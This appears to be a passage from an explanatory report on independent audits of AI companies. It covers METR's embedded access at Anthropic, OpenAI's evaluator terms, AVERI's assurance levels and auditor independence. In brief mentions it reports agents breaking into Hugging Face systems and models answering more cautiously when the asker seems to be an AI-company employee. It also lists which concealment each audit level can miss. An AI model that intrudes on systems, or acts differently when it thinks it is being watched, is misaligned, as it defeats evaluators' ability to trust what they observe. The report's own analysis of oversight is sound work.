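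METR had more access in a later project but could publish less of the evidence. From mid-August to late October 2026, it used internal data and staff interviews to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

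Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but the public can't see the redacted evidence and has to trust METR's judgement about it.

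### The letter on embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic and give them access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI, published a letter setting out minimum conditions. More than 100 researchers signed it at first, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

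The letter asks for the following, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*:

- Evaluators get the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors, and can speak to its board.
- They can publish what they find, and the company can't retaliate.
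- AI companies don't own or govern them, and do no other significant business with them.
- No payment depends on their findings.
- Each company admits several evaluators with different specialities.

The same day, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic is paying for the work directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund such evaluators or to decide what they may see. Accenture and Anthropic had already agreed in December 2025 to work together to help large businesses adopt Claude, which seems to conflict with the letter's condition on other business.

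The right to publish was hard to settle. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control, according to people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions and that the evaluators it already knew had control over their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports.

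On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise publicly without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators start with less access, including SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest of three tiers. Evaluators in that tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish.

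METR's staff can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Withholding customer data protects patients, but it also prevents even the best-placed evaluators at Anthropic from checking what its models tell doctors.

OpenAI's terms, announced on 16 November, are narrower. It admitted METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own task. Apollo, for instance, has six people working there for four months on whether models try to subvert the safeguards around them. They can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts them, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages.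 Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of each team. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who gives these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi), welcomes the project but points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI says no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

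OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers, one of whom was the technical contact for outside evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was improper sharing of information during an outside safety project. Whether or not the firings were fair, they may make other employees hesitate to talk to evaluators. The letter's protection against retaliation would be more useful if it also covered employees.

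### AVERI's four levels

An audit can be a three-week test or years of inspection, so readers need to know how much to trust its result. AVERI, which graded the replies in the Gemini pilot, led a proposal for four *AI Assurance Levels*. The costs in the table are rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | The model through its programming interface, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Any deliberate concealment |
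| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, interviews across departments | Negligence, cherry-picked results, rules that staff ignore | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything relevant, including training data and decisions as they happen | Most concealment | Rigged monitoring, collusion between several parties |
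| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams, surprise inspections, tests of the hardware | Even fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new ways of cheating |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for leading AI systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. METR's work on Anthropic's research speed resembles level 2 in its length and use of interviews, but it covered only a few questions.

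The proposal suits the hospital better than the American state laws do, because it covers ordinary errors, such as false medical information, as well as catastrophes. But a level 1 audit would cost a single hospital at least $300,000, and the auditors would take most of the company's statements on trust. Several hospitals that used the same assistant could share the cost of one audit.

A higher level gives more confidence in the result, but it also means the auditor sees more secrets that could leak. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material only on site, to part of the team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share.

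### Who checks the auditor?

An auditor that depends on a company's money may judge that company too leniently. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. They also warn about evaluators who own shares in AI companies or later take jobs there.

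METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models, which it needs for its research. Refusing fees therefore only partly protects an evaluator's independence, since a company that can withdraw access still has influence over it. David Sacks has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. From level 3 upwards, they would also require audits to be funded by someone other than the audited company. Anthropic says that pooled or government funds should eventually pay for evaluators. Pooled funding has a precedent in Germany, where more than 20 business owners founded an inspection association after a brewery boiler exploded in 1865. The association grew into the TÜV safety inspectors. A pool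 also needs an independent body to assign the auditors.

Auditors can leak secrets as well. An evaluator who visits four AI companies learns things that each would like to know about the others, and thieves might find the evaluator's laptop easier to attack than the companies' servers. Precautions proposed in the October talks included having company employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. But an observer could see the evaluators' test questions, and there are few qualified evaluators to spread among the companies. Separate computers for each company and waiting periods between jobs would harm the audit less.

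Someone then has to check that the auditor is honest and competent. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* calls this the *recursive oversight problem*, because each new overseer learns more secrets and needs overseeing too. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect accounting firms. At level 3, an oversight body would also receive the unredacted reports.

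Such a body would make lazy or dishonest audits riskier for the auditor, but it would also hold every company's secrets and need an overseer of its own. Checks that don't reveal the secrets are a way to avoid this chain of overseers. A second auditor could confirm from an attestation that the agreed program had counted the hospital's dangerous replies, without reading any of them. This works for a count, but much less well for a judgement such as whether a company takes safety seriously, where the best protection may be a second team that reaches its own conclusion.

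### A person inside or a program that reads everything

An embedded person can notice things that nobody thought to ask about. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research sent researchers to investigate. They had planned two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit. A program told to analyse the original files might have processed them without reporting the gaps.

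People can't read everything, though. The same researchers had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents, which often missed important details or made mistakes. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Chiodo also worries that evaluators will become too friendly with the staff to criticise them.

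A model may also behave differently for someone inside the company. Transluce found that models' answers changed slightly depending on who appeared to be asking, and tended to be more cautious for employees of AI companies. An evaluator testing the assistant from a company account could therefore see safer advice than a doctor gets.

An automated check inside an enclave can read every real conversation at the hospital without revealing the notes to anyone, whereas an embedded person would have to see the notes to check them. Friendships with the staff can't influence it either. But it checks only for what its plan specifies. If the plan covers only dangerous doses, the program will count those and miss a reply that tells a doctor to stop a drug the patient needs.

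The hospital could use both evaluators inside the company and an enclave, and give them different material. The evaluators would read incident reports, interview engineers and inspect the monitoring rules, but have no access to patients' notes. The enclave would read the notes and release only totals. If an engineer mentioned that a new version sometimes ignored allergies, the evaluators could write a question about it. Once every party had signed the new plan, the enclave could count the cases.
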